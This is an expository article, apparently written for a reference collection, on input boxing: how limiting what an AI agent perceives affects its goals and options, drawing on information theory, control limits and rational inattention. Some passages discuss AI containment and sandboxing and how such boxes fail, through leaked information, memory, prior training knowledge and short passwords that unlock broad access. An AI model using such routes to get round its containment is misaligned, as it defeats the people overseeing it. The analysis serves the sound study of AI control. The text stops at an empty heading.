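# Limiting what an AI agent perceives: effects on its goals and its options

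## What it means to limit an agent's inputs, and what "pursues" can mean

In economics and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and uses it to choose actions. Shoppers, warehouse robots and language models that run commands on a computer are all agents. No agent has complete information. The surroundings may set the limit, as when a shelf blocks a camera, or a designer may set it by deleting documents from a model's training data or cutting a running model off from the internet. Containing an AI system by restricting its inputs rather than its outputs is called input boxing. The hope is that a system cannot act on what it has no way of knowing. It is much less clear whether such a limit changes what the agent pursues or only how well it pursues it, partly because "pursues" has several meanings.

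### The agent loop

The usual formal description of an agent comes from operations research. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces it with a robot finding its way around an office building. At each moment the world is in some state, which here includes the robot's true position. The robot takes an action, which changes the state with some probability and brings a reward that depends on the state and the action. The rule that assigns the rewards is the objective. The robot acts best when it maximizes its expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less than early ones.

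The robot receives only an observation, which depends on the state of the world but doesn't fully reveal it. A corridor sometimes looks like a corner, and many junctions look alike. This is called partial observability. A robot that reacted only to its latest observation would do the same thing in every place that looked the same, so it needs a memory. Kaelbling and colleagues give it a "belief state", which lists the probability of each state the world might be in. The robot updates these probabilities after every action and observation.

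Their smallest example has four squares in a row, numbered from west to east. Square three is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot is equally likely to start on any of those three. Each attempted move goes the intended way nine times in ten and the opposite way otherwise, except that a move blocked by the end of the row leaves the robot where it is. The robot tries to go east and does not find the goal. The probabilities that it is on squares one, two and four are now 10%, 45% and 45%. It tries east again, still without finding the goal, and the probability that it is on square four rises to 74%. Although the three squares look identical, the robot has come close to locating itself by using its map, its memory and its failure to find the goal.

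Partial observability does not change the agent's objective in this model. The agent still maximises expected reward, as it would if it could observe everything. The model also does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Stopping to read a sign takes time but provides information, so an agent with a poor view may have good reason to stop.

*Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) defines an agent's history as the sequence of its past actions and observations. The agent's next action may depend on that history and on chance, but on nothing else about the environment. An input bottleneck, meaning any limit on the information that reaches an agent's decisions, therefore works by making the history less informative or by penalizing the agent for using part of it. The agent's prior beliefs are separate from its history, and in a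 trained model many of them come from the training data.

### Measuring information in bits

Entropy is the standard measure of uncertainty. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), the entropy in bits is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A question with two equally likely answers has an entropy of 1 bit, the suit of a card drawn at random from a full deck has 2 bits, and a question with a known answer has 0 bits.

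Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. Suppose a warehouse aisle is equally likely to be blocked or clear, and a sensor reports which, correctly 90% of the time. The initial uncertainty is 1 bit. After either reading, one state has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, so the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The sensor therefore removes about 0.53 bits, a little over half of the initial uncertainty. A sensor that was right only half the time would remove none.

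Mutual information detects any kind of dependence between two variables, because it is zero only when they are independent. This makes it useful for thinking about leakage, which is withheld information that reaches the agent by another route. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, illustrates the point with playing cards. A card's colour provides half the information needed to identify its suit, while its face value provides none. A designer who hides the suit but shows the colour has therefore hidden only one of the suit's two bits. Signals that are useless alone can also be informative together. For example, the result of one coin toss gives no information about whether it matches a second, but the two results together settle it.

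The result that people most often cite in favour of limiting inputs is the data-processing inequality. Let X be the state of the aisle, Y the sensor reading, and Z anything that a program computes from Y. Then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), which means that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Chodrow proves this by counting what Y and Z together reveal about X in two ways. Someone who learns Z first gains I(X;Z), and then whatever Y adds. Someone who learns Y first gains I(X;Y), and then nothing from Z, since Z is only a computation on Y. The two totals must be equal, and what Y adds after Z cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y). For example, if faulty software flips one reading in ten at random, the 90% sensor becomes an 82% sensor and the 0.53 bits shrink to 0.32. No later processing can restore the lost information from the flipped readings alone. The same limit applies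 to the agent as a whole. Its actions depend on the environment only through its history, so they cannot reflect more about the environment than the history does, however intelligent the agent is.

That guarantee holds only, in Chodrow's words, "in the absence of additional information sources". A second sensor of the same quality, with independent errors, raises the total from 0.53 to 0.74 bits. Memory also counts as a source. Buscemi (2016) proves in *Reverse Data-Processing Theorems and Computational Second Laws* that data-processing inequalities hold for a system exactly when it evolves without an external memory, so a file of notes from before the filter was added is enough to violate that condition.

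The inequality also does not make processing useless. According to *Information, Processes and Games* (2016), much of the practical value of computation lies in discarding irrelevant information and keeping what is needed. A more basic reservation is that Shannon's measures, the entropy and mutual information defined above, assume an observer with unlimited computing power, which no real agent has. Such an observer would already know every consequence of the facts it has. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of the information that an observer with limited computing power can use, and computation can increase it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned almost nothing by Shannon's measures, yet reached superhuman strength from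 the rules and a learning algorithm, with no human games to learn from.

The two accounts are compatible, but they have different implications for a designer. Withholding a sensor reading keeps an agent from knowing whether an aisle is blocked today, as long as nothing else it can access depends on the answer. Withholding a textbook is weaker protection if the agent can work out the contents from what it already has.

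### Filters, prices and where a limit can sit

There are two kinds of input bottleneck. A fixed filter removes information that the designer has chosen, regardless of what the agent would prefer to see. An information cost penalizes the agent for each unit of information it uses and lets it choose what to attend to. The second idea comes from the economics of "rational inattention", which studies how people who cannot process everything available to them direct their attention to what is most useful. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) illustrates the difference with a manager who sets a price without full knowledge of the market. If the manager receives a noisy report of a given form, the report determines which mistakes the manager makes. If the manager can instead look into anything, with effort, the mistakes are partly chosen and tend to occur where they do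 least harm.

In the standard model the agent maximises its expected utility minus λ·I, where I is the mutual information between the state and the agent's action and λ is the penalty per bit. If a correct judgement in the aisle example earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, the review's formula for the best choice makes the odds of being right equal to 2 to the power of the reward divided by the penalty. At half a point per bit the odds are 4 to 1, so the agent is right 80% of the time. Doubling the reward raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. The 90% sensor of the earlier example is a fixed filter, so it stays at 90% whatever the reward. As the penalty falls towards zero the agent approaches full information, which *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) takes as the limiting case. An agent behind a fixed filter never approaches full information, because it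 cannot obtain what the designer has removed.

In early work on the theory, the economist Christopher Sims used a hybrid in which the number of bits has a hard cap but the agent chooses their content.

*Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* (2022) describes the attention cost as an addition to the actor's objective, which is algebraically correct. The added term penalizes the use of information but leaves the scoring of outcomes unchanged. An agent with this cost still ranks a delivered parcel above an undelivered one, by the same margin as before.

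An agent's inputs can be limited at several points. The earliest is the training data. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most frontier labs do some basic filtering of training data for safety. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a more elaborate version. Before the main training begins, a list of blocked terms picks out documents that may bear on biological threats, and a small classifier then reviews them. For a robot, the natural place for a limit is the sensors. For a language model already in use, it is the text of the user's request and of any files, web pages and program outputs that come with it. OpenAI's *Sandboxing* explains that the company's coding agent, Codex, runs local tasks by default in a sandbox, a computing environment that restricts which files the model can open and which commands it can run.

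Limiting network access is also important, since an open connection makes most other limits easy to get around. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex's standard mode on a user's own machine keeps the network off unless the user turns it on, and the user can then allow or refuse particular domains. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the company's most advanced models work with a stored version of the web during training instead of the live one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, likewise lists sandboxed environments as the means of containing models during research.

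All of these are fixed filters. Much of the theory of how limited information changes an agent's choices is instead about information costs, where the agent itself chooses what to ignore. Theorems about that kind of agent may not apply to an agent whose designer has hidden something from it.

### Five things that "changing what it pursues" can mean

Suppose a robot carries parcels from the four aisles of a warehouse to a loading bay. Someone moves a tall shelf, which blocks the robot's camera from seeing into aisle 4. A month later, the logs show that the robot hardly ever goes there. We can't tell from the logs alone whether the missing view has changed what the robot pursues, because at least five different things could explain them.

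The simplest possibility is that the agent acts differently while its goals stay the same. Suppose that aisle 4 is also the short route to the loading bay. It takes one minute when clear and five when blocked, while the long route always takes two. When the robot could see, it took the short route whenever the aisle was clear. It still wants to arrive as quickly as possible, but now it has to choose by average time. By day the aisle is blocked half the time, so the short route averages three minutes and the robot takes the long one. At night the aisle is blocked one time in ten, so the short route averages 1.4 minutes and the robot still uses it.

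A different consideration set is a stronger change. An agent's consideration set is the set of available options that it chooses with positive probability. If the robot could check aisle 4 only by a slow scan that was never worth the time, it might take the way round at all hours. It would still be able to enter the aisle, but the probability of its doing so would be zero. Its goal need not have changed in this case either, so the two descriptions overlap.

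The robot may also have different intermediate goals, states it aims for on the way to something else. It might now make regular trips to the far end of aisle 3, where it can see round the shelf. An observer who didn't know about the camera could easily conclude that going to aisle 3 was a goal in itself.

Separately, a trained agent's behaviour may be directed at a different goal from the objective it was trained on. If the shelf was there throughout training, "fetch parcels" and "fetch parcels from the aisles in view" may have earned the same reward, so the agent could have learned either one.

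Finally, blocking a camera can change the objective itself, depending on how the reward is computed. In the model of Kaelbling and colleagues, the reward depends on the true state, so a parcel from aisle 4 counts whether or not anyone sees it. Arumugam and Van Roy compute the reward from the action and the observation. If the warehouse awards a point for each parcel that the camera records leaving a shelf, parcels from aisle 4 stop counting once the camera is blocked, even though the formula is the same.

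Watching the robot for longer would not necessarily separate these cases. Economists have the same difficulty with shoppers, whose choices reflect both what they like and what they noticed (Caplin, 2016, *Measuring and Modeling Attention*). Intervening helps more. If the shelf stays where it is and the robot receives a reliable message that aisle 4 is clear and holds a parcel it needs, a robot with its old goals will go, and so will one that had stayed away only because checking the aisle took too much effort. A robot that scores only what its camera records has no reason to go, and neither does one that learned to fetch from the aisles in view. If the shelf is then moved away, the camera-scored robot will go back to work in aisle 4, since parcels there count toward its score again. A robot whose training fixed on three particular aisles may keep avoiding the fourth even when it can see it.

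If a limit on inputs has changed only the robot's actions, the old behaviour returns as soon as the robot regains the information by any route. The new behaviour may outlast the limit if the robot's learned goal has changed. The following sections cover these effects one at a time, starting with the simplest, the effect on how much an agent can achieve.

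## How much an agent can achieve per bit of information

### The value of free information

During the day, the robot that cannot see into aisle 4 always takes the long route, which takes two minutes. A robot that could see into the aisle would take the short route whenever the aisle was open, which is half the time, and would average 1.5 minutes per trip. Knowing whether the aisle is open therefore saves an average of half a minute per trip.

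In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information never has a negative expected value for a rational agent acting alone. Others had the idea earlier. According to Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version on two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

The proof compares two sums. For each possible report k and each action j, let g(k,j) be the probability of the report times the expected utility of the action given that report. An agent that acts without the report must choose one action for all cases, so it can expect at most max_j Σ_k g(k,j). An agent that reads the report first can choose separately for each case and expects Σ_k max_j g(k,j). This cannot be smaller, because the agent can still pick the same action every time. In the warehouse the utilities are minutes lost, so the agent wants the smallest total. The short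 route contributes 0.5 minutes from the clear trips and 2.5 from the blocked ones, and the long route contributes 1 and 1. A robot that must commit to one route therefore has an expected loss of 3 minutes on the short route or 2 on the long one, while a robot that can choose case by case reduces this to 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 minutes.

Information has positive value only if it might change what the agent does. The short route is worth taking when the chance of blockage is below one in four. A sensor that is right 70% of the time supplies about 0.12 bits but never brings the daytime chance that low, so it saves no time. One that is right 90% of the time supplies 0.53 bits and saves 18 seconds a trip.

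In the early 1950s David Blackwell proved a related theorem comparing sources of information. One source is at least as useful as another to every expected-utility maximizer, in every decision problem, exactly when adding noise to the first could produce the second. A fixed filter's output meets this condition because it depends only on what the agent would otherwise have seen. A filtered agent therefore cannot expect to do better than an unfiltered one, and it does worse whenever the missing information would have improved a choice.

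Good's theorem holds only under certain conditions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false". Looking must use no resources and must not change the situation. Skyrms illustrates the second condition with a film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The agent must also be certain that it will draw the right conclusion and act on it. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to agents whose beliefs are too imprecise to be represented by single probabilities. The theorem can also fail when several parties interact, because one party's knowledge can change how the others behave.

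A stranger exception comes from evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an action partly by what the action is evidence for. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take just an opaque box, or take it along with a second box that visibly holds a thousand dollars. A fairly reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to leave the second box. An evidential agent takes just the opaque box, and it refuses a free look inside first. It refuses because after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the million is missing.

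None of this applies to the delivery robot, since the filter only makes it perform worse. For a single decision, there is also a limit to how much worse. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that if losses range from 0 to L_max, an observation is worth at most L_max·√(I/2), where I is the information it gives about the facts that matter, in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The robot's best and worst trips differ by four minutes, so by this formula the 90% sensor can save at most 1.7 minutes, well above the 0.3 minutes it actually saves.

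However, the ceiling scales with the square root of the information, so removing 99% of the information lowers it by only 90%. The ceiling also rises in proportion to the stakes, so even a little information may be worth a great deal if one correct decision matters enough.

Gambling is a special case in which bits convert into results at a fixed rate. *Jarzynski-type equalities in gambling* (2015) considers a gambler who always bets the fraction of their money that makes it grow fastest in the long run. A tip about a bet's outcome raises the average growth rate by exactly the mutual information between the tip and the outcome. On a fair coin at even odds, a tip that is right nine times in ten provides 0.53 bits, so the gambler's money grows in the long run by a factor of 2^0.53, or about 1.44, per bet.

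### Touchette and Lloyd's limit on control

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, looked for a general relation between the information a controller has and what it can do. They measured control by how much the controller reduces a system's entropy, that is, by how much more predictable it makes the system. They acknowledged that a predictable state may not be the desired one, but they regarded reducing entropy as a prerequisite for control.

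A controller may act without any information about the system's current state, as a heater on a timer does, or it may measure the state first, as a thermostat does. Engineers speak of open-loop and closed-loop control. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* uses the plainer terms "blind" and "sighted". If X is the system's initial state and C is the controller's action, the limit is

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;C).

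The left side is the reduction in entropy the controller achieves. ΔH_blind is the largest reduction any blind controller can achieve with the same set of actions, and I(X;C) is the mutual information between the state and the action.

The simplest example is a coin under a cup, equally likely to show heads or tails, which a controller can turn over or leave alone. A blind controller achieves nothing, because the coin remains equally likely to show either side. A controller that looks first can turn over tails and leave heads alone, so the coin always ends up heads. One bit of information has then removed one bit of entropy. If the controller misreads the coin one time in ten, the coin ends up heads 90% of the time. The remaining entropy is 0.47 bits, so the controller has removed 0.53 bits, which equals the information its reading gave it about the coin.

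A controller does not always gain this much from information. Suppose the coin already shows heads 90% of the time and the controller trusts the same imperfect reading. The reading contains about 0.21 bits, but the coin still ends up heads 90% of the time, the same as if the controller had left it alone.

The information a task requires also depends on which actions the agent can take, and some actions make information unnecessary. If the controller can pick up the coin and place it heads up, it removes the whole bit of uncertainty without looking. A robot that can shut every door in a building does not need to know which ones were open.

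The proof of the limit groups the occasions on which the controller chose the same action, c. On those occasions, it acted as a blind controller that always chooses c would have acted on the states that led to that choice. It therefore cannot have reduced the entropy of those states by more than ΔH_blind. Averaging over all the actions gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_blind, where X′ is the final state. The final state is at least as uncertain to someone who does not know the action, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C). Subtracting H(X′) from H(X) then gives the limit, because H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information.

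Touchette and Lloyd (2004) state explicitly in their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, that ΔH_blind is a maximum over all possible starting distributions. *Proof Explained* uses a guessing game to show why this matters. A computer holds a secret five-bit string, and the player enters a guess. A correct guess produces the output 00000, and a wrong one produces any other string at random.

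Suppose the player knows that the secret is one of two equally likely strings. The best blind guess is right half the time and leaves about 3.5 bits of entropy in the output, up from one bit at the start. A player who learns which string it is always gets 00000, so one bit of information improves the result by about 3.5 bits. The limit still holds because its baseline is zero, since a blind player facing a secret that never varied would start and finish with no entropy. Measured against that baseline, the sighted player has used one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy. But taking one bit of information away from an agent can make its result more than one bit worse.

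The benefit of each additional bit can also be very uneven. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* describes a gentler version of the game, in which a wrong guess returns the secret string and all 32 strings are equally likely. The best blind guess leaves 4.94 bits of entropy. Seeing the first bit of the secret lowers this only to 4.85, seeing four bits lowers it to 2.83, and seeing all five lowers it to zero. So if the player has only one try, a filter that hides one bit of the secret leaves more than half as much entropy as a filter that hides all five.

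An agent can also have information and use it badly. A player who saw all five bits but always entered the opposite string would do worse than a good blind guesser.

A limit on information is most effective when the system drifts out of control by itself. Touchette and Lloyd's example is a chaotic system in which every available action increases the uncertainty about its position. If that uncertainty at least doubles at each step, the controller needs at least one new bit per step to keep the system where it is. With fewer bits, it will lose control, however well it processes them.

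The limit can also be used to test for leakage. If an agent reduces entropy by more than any blind agent could, it must have had at least as much information as the difference. The test can considerably underestimate that information. In the gentler guessing game, a blind player can remove at most one bit of entropy, and a player who sees four bits removes 2.17. An observer who knew only these two reductions could infer that the player had at least 1.17 bits. Running the game with only secrets that end in 1 raises the estimate to three bits, which is still below the true four.

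### Input boxing and the password problem

The most explicit proposal for input boxing builds on Touchette and Lloyd's result. At time T, an agent has an amount of information I_T, which is what it started with plus what it has since taken in, minus what it has used up. Bringing about an outcome X, such as escape from the computer that contains it, requires an amount I_X, so the agent cannot bring about X while I_T is smaller than I_X. The agent is assumed to draw every possible conclusion from its information, so the guarantee is meant to hold however intelligent it is.

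They recognise that keeping I_T low would be difficult, since even a poor camera might pick up vibrations from nearby voices. As weaker measures, they suggest withholding only the information that dangerous actions depend on, or delaying everything the agent receives by a day, which would hamper it in fast-moving tasks such as trading shares. They accept that withholding only some information gives up the general guarantee.

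The definition has two problems even if no information leaks. First, I_X is supposed to depend only on the outside world, but it also depends on what the controller can do. In the coin example, getting heads took one bit for a controller that could only turn the coin over and zero bits for one that could put it down heads up. Second, an agent can guess. A blind controller gets heads half the time, so a shortage of information makes success less likely but not impossible.

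Acting on information only sometimes uses it up. Once the controller has set the coin to heads, its earlier observation provides no further information about the coin, and in that sense the bit is used up. But an agent can keep using a password until someone changes it.

Passwords raise a more serious problem. John Wentworth, a researcher who works on the theory of agents, conjectured that N extra bits of observation could give an agent at most N extra bits of influence over the world. He then found a counterexample, in which a random 50-bit password protects a channel that can transmit a million-bit message. The agent enters a password and a message of its choice. If the password is right, the message goes through, and otherwise the output is zero.

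An agent that does not know the password has one chance in 2^50 of guessing it, so it transmits about a billionth of a bit on average. If it observes the password, it can transmit the full million bits, so fifty bits of observation increase its influence by almost a million bits. With a one-bit password, an agent that hasn't seen it would guess correctly half the time and transmit about half a million bits on average, so knowing that bit roughly doubles its capacity.

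Wentworth's example is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's limit. The limit applies to how much entropy the agent removes, while Wentworth counts how many different outcomes the agent can select by choosing its action. If the output starts blank, replacing it with a chosen message removes no entropy, however important the message is.

The limit would offer little protection even if the password let the agent remove entropy. Suppose the correct password lets it overwrite a million bits of random data with zeros. A blind agent could do the same if the password were always the same, and ΔH_blind covers every starting distribution, including that one. The limit is therefore a million bits plus fifty. When the password is random, a blind agent would remove almost no entropy, but an agent that learns the password can remove a million bits without violating Touchette and Lloyd's inequality.

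The proposers of input boxing answer that a password is useful only because it gives the agent access to further information, which a proper box would also block. That may be true of a password to an archive, but not of Wentworth's channel, where the agent itself sends the long message and doesn't need to receive anything back.

They also argue that the immediate benefit of a password cannot exceed the information in the password and the agent's prior knowledge combined. The agent needs a message to send, but the message need not contain any information about the world. It might be a million binary digits of pi, which a short program can compute. To achieve a particular effect, the agent must know something about the receiver, such as which commands a machine will obey. A language model would probably have learned that in training. Their argument therefore supports restricting what an agent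 learns beforehand more strongly than it supports restricting what the agent observes later.

Another reply to Wentworth is that the agent supplies only the password to such a lock, and someone else must already have built the mechanism that turns fifty bits into a million. One attempt to make this precise models the world as a string of bits that changes through simple reversible operations. Writing out a lock's rules in full takes more bits than the lock lets the agent control, because each controlled bit requires the addresses of four others. But the rules of a real lock are usually regular, so a much shorter description will do. The conclusion is that one bit of observation can still have an unlimited effect if the world is suitably arranged.

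People have deliberately built computer networks so that an administrator's short password controls a great deal. The number of bits that reach an agent on such a network is therefore a poor guide to what it can do there. A designer has to work out which short pieces of information give broad access, keep those from the agent, and limit how much access any one of them gives.

### When a bottleneck forces an agent to build a model

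The case for input boxing also draws on the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity steady, as a thermostat does. Their paper is titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If that is true, a designer could prevent an agent from controlling its surroundings by preventing it from modelling them.

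Conant and Ashby prove a much weaker claim. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that their proof gives the regulator perfect information about the system's state. The proof then shows that the best regulator with no unnecessary randomness chooses its output as a function of that state. A device that just copied the state to its output would count as a model. "Good" is also misleading, since it means only that the outcome has as little entropy as possible. A commenter on Wentworth's post notes that a regulator could meet this definition by reliably leaving the streets full of garbage.

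In Wentworth's repaired version, the agent first receives data about the system and can keep only part of it in memory. It then receives a second input, which determines its task, and chooses an action based on both the memory and this input. Wentworth proves that if the agent acts optimally, keeps no more information than it needs, and faces a varied enough range of tasks, its memory must correspond exactly to the probabilities of the system's possible states given the original data.

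Suppose the warehouse robot gets one look at all four aisles each morning and receives its orders later. If every order were for aisle 4, it would need to remember only what was relevant to aisle 4. If an order could be for any aisle, it has to remember something about all of them, though it can forget the colour of the shelves. If its view was poor, it should remember how likely each aisle is to be blocked, because a route worth trying at a 10% risk may not be worth trying at 50%.

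In the proof, two morning views that give the same probabilities also have the same best response to every possible order, so an agent with the smallest sufficient memory will not distinguish between them. If the probabilities differ, the agent has to remember which view it had, provided that the best responses differ for at least one order. The orders are "varied enough" when such an order exists for every two views with different probabilities, which is a strong condition. Deliveries with fixed route times would not meet it, because the robot would take the short route whether the risk was 10% or 15%. The orders would also have to differ in how much a delay mattered.

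The agent must keep everything that could be relevant because it does not know what it will have to do, and it must discard the rest because its memory is limited. With unlimited memory, the robot could store the original images and perform just as well without turning them into a compact model. If its memory were too small to hold the probabilities, it could no longer act optimally and the theorem would not apply. A memory limit can therefore encourage an agent to build a model or, if it is too tight, prevent the agent from having an adequate one. If the morning view is filtered, the robot still keeps the best probabilities it can get, but they will be less certain.

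The theorem applies only to perfect agents with the smallest possible memories, and trained systems meet neither condition. It also does not specify how the agent stores the probabilities, so it does not imply that the agent contains anything like a map. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends Wentworth's approach to systems in which chance affects the outcome.

More recent theorems replace the requirement of perfect performance with a limit on regret, the amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible result. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent with low enough regret across a varied set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can recover the model from the agent's choices. The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models,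 even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and also covers agents that act partly at random.

Memory matters more when an agent sees only part of the world. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves that such an agent needs a memory resembling the belief state of Kaelbling and colleagues to achieve low average regret. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that receive no explicit description of their task or surroundings and must infer both from experience. These agents must hold everything they know about the world in memory.

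In all these results, good performance implies that the agent has a model. They do not show that narrowing an agent's inputs will make it learn one, since the agent may perform badly instead. But if an agent keeps doing well across many tasks that depend on information the designer has hidden, that information is probably still reaching it.

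## How costly information changes which options an agent considers

A warehouse robot that can check an aisle only by a slow scan may drop that aisle from its consideration set, even though going there would be worthwhile on some days. The economic theory of rational inattention describes when this happens. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) assumed that people's observations affect their actions only through a channel of limited capacity, and showed that this limit can slow their reactions much as a cost of changing course would. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) applied the idea to choices among separate options, replacing the fixed capacity with a cost per unit of information.

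### The choice rule

Let s be the state of the world, a the agent's action, and u(a,s) the payoff. Before acting, the agent may investigate the state in any way it likes, for instance by looking closely at one aspect and ignoring everything else. The result is a probability p(a|s) of taking each action in each state. The agent chooses these probabilities to maximise

E[u(a,s)] − λ·I(s;a),

where I(s;a) is, as before, the mutual information between state and action, and λ is its price, now per nat instead of per bit. A price of 0.5 per nat is about 0.35 per bit.

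The cost depends on the agent's actions, not on everything it might have learned, because an agent never acquires costly information that wouldn't change its action. Matějka and McKay justify using mutual information to measure this cost by imagining an agent that incurs a fixed cost for each yes-or-no question. If it chooses its questions well, the expected number of questions is proportional to the mutual information.

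The best strategy satisfies

p(a|s) = p(a)·exp(u(a,s)/λ) / Σ_b p(b)·exp(u(b,s)/λ),

where p(a) is the probability of action a averaged over all the states. To see why, suppose the agent picks a slightly more often in state s. It gains u(a,s) on those occasions, and the extra information costs it λ·ln(p(a|s)/p(a)), which is positive if it already picks a more often in this state than on average. Gain minus cost must be equal for all the options it uses in that state, since otherwise it could do better by moving some probability from one to another. Rearranging that condition gives the rule.

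The average p(a) acts as a weight on each option. It depends on the agent's prior beliefs, the possible payoffs and how costly information is, but not on which state has occurred. If the weight is zero, the agent never picks the option, however good it would be in that state.

Caplin gives the condition that determines which weights are zero. If μ(s) is the prior probability of state s, every option must satisfy

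Σ_s μ(s)·exp(u(a,s)/λ) / Σ_b p(b)·exp(u(b,s)/λ) ≤ 1.

In each state, the fraction compares option a with the mix of options that the agent already uses. For an option in use, the average of these fractions is exactly 1. If the average is below 1, the agent never chooses the option. The exponentials favour options that are very good in some states and bad in others, provided that the agent can find out easily enough which state it is in.

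### Three options and two prices

Matějka and McKay illustrate their model with a traveller who can take a red bus (option A), a blue bus (option B) or a train (option C). Suppose exactly one bus is fast each day, and each is equally likely to be the fast one. A bus is worth 1 to the traveller if it is fast and 0 if it is slow, while the train is always worth 0.7. A traveller with full information would take the fast bus every day and never the train.

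At a price of 0.5 per nat, a traveller choosing between the two buses picks the right one with odds of e² to 1, or 88% of the time. This takes 0.33 nats (0.47 bits) of information and costs 0.16. The net value is 0.72, slightly more than the train's 0.7, so the traveller never takes the train. At a price of 1 per nat, the best strategy using only the buses picks the right one 73% of the time and costs 0.11, for a net value of 0.62. This is less than the train's 0.7, so the traveller does better to learn nothing and always take the train.

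The net value of choosing between the buses is λ·ln((1+exp(1/λ))/2), which is 0.717 at the lower price and 0.620 at the higher one. The traveller always takes the train if its payoff is higher than this and never takes it if its payoff is lower. If the train's payoff is 0.7, the traveller switches to it when the price of information reaches about 0.555. Just below that price, the traveller still uses 0.41 bits a day and takes the fast bus 86% of the time. Just above it, the traveller uses no information, and the consideration set changes from the two buses to the train alone.

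The traveller's utility function does not change when information becomes harder to get. A fast bus is still worth 1 and the train 0.7. Yet an observer who saw the traveller give up the buses for a certain 0.7 would say that the traveller had become cautious. That conclusion would seem unavoidable if the observer assumed that the traveller could still find the fast bus 88% of the time, because the traveller would then appear to be turning down an 88% chance of 1.

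The sudden switch depends on the information having a constant price. Suppose instead that, as in Sims's version, the traveller has a fixed allowance of 0.2 bits a day on average. The traveller then does best by taking the train on about half the days and picking the right bus 86% of the time on the others, which earns about 0.78 a day on average. Spreading the information evenly would let the traveller pick the right bus 76% of the time, every day, and earn only 0.76. All three options therefore stay in use, and with a smaller allowance the traveller takes the bus less often but still takes it sometimes.

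A fixed filter can remove options as completely as a price on information can. If the only report about the buses is right 65% of the time, the traveller takes the train every day, even though the report is free. Doubling every payoff has the same effect on behaviour as halving the price of information, so the traveller who paid 1 per nat goes back to the buses and picks the right one 88% of the time. The traveller with the 65% report, however, stays on the train, because following the report has an expected payoff of 1.3, which is still less than the train's 1.4.

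An agent with fixed information can also stop choosing an option because that option has improved. In an example from Matějka and McKay, two states are equally likely. The first option has a payoff of −2 in one state and 4 in the other, while the second has payoffs of 0 and −2. The agent's only evidence is a slightly noisy reading of the second option's payoff, which is enough to reveal the state, so it takes each option half the time. If the second option improves to 0 in both states, the reading no longer distinguishes them, and the agent always takes the first option, whose average payoff is 1. By contrast, Matějka and McKay prove that if an agent chooses its own information and gives up a fixed amount of payoff for each unit, it picks an option at least as often as before when that option improves and nothing else changes.

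### How the other options matter

Whether an agent considers an option depends on what else is available. Suppose the train's payoff is only 0.5 and each bus is fast half the time, so all three options have the same average payoff. When one bus is fast, the other now tends to be slow, but not always. If information costs 0.4 per nat, the rule implies that the traveller never takes the train once the correlation between the buses' speeds is below about −0.3. At that correlation, the train would still be the best choice on about 17% of days, when both buses are slow. But comparing the buses usually reveals a good option, and finding out whether both are slow isn't worth the extra cost.

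If the buses instead always run at the same speed, the traveller treats them as a single option. This avoids an objection that the economist Gerard Debreu raised against the standard logit model, which has the same exponential form but no weights that depend on prior beliefs. Adding an identical bus in another colour should not change how often someone takes the bus, but the logit model implies that someone who takes it half the time would start taking it two thirds of the time.

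*Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) gives general conditions for finding the consideration set, the options an agent considers. In simple settings, these are the options that are best when judged individually. In richer settings, an observer can work out the set only by looking at all the options together. The set is often small even when unlimited options are available. For example, Maćkowiak and colleagues mention a seller who could charge any price but finds it best to alternate between a regular price and a sale price.

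Marketing researchers use "consideration set" differently, to mean the products a shopper notices. In their models, the shopper chooses the best of those products. Caplin points out that this can lead to absurd predictions. Someone who knows that one of two boxes contains a million dollars, and has looked only into the empty one, would have to choose the empty one. A rationally inattentive agent would take the other box without looking inside first. That agent knows about every option, and it leaves some out of its consideration set because, given what it already believes, they are not worth investigating.

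An agent can start using an option it had ignored simply because another option has become available. If the new option makes it worthwhile to investigate, the agent may find that the ignored option is sometimes the best one.

### Separating preferences from perception

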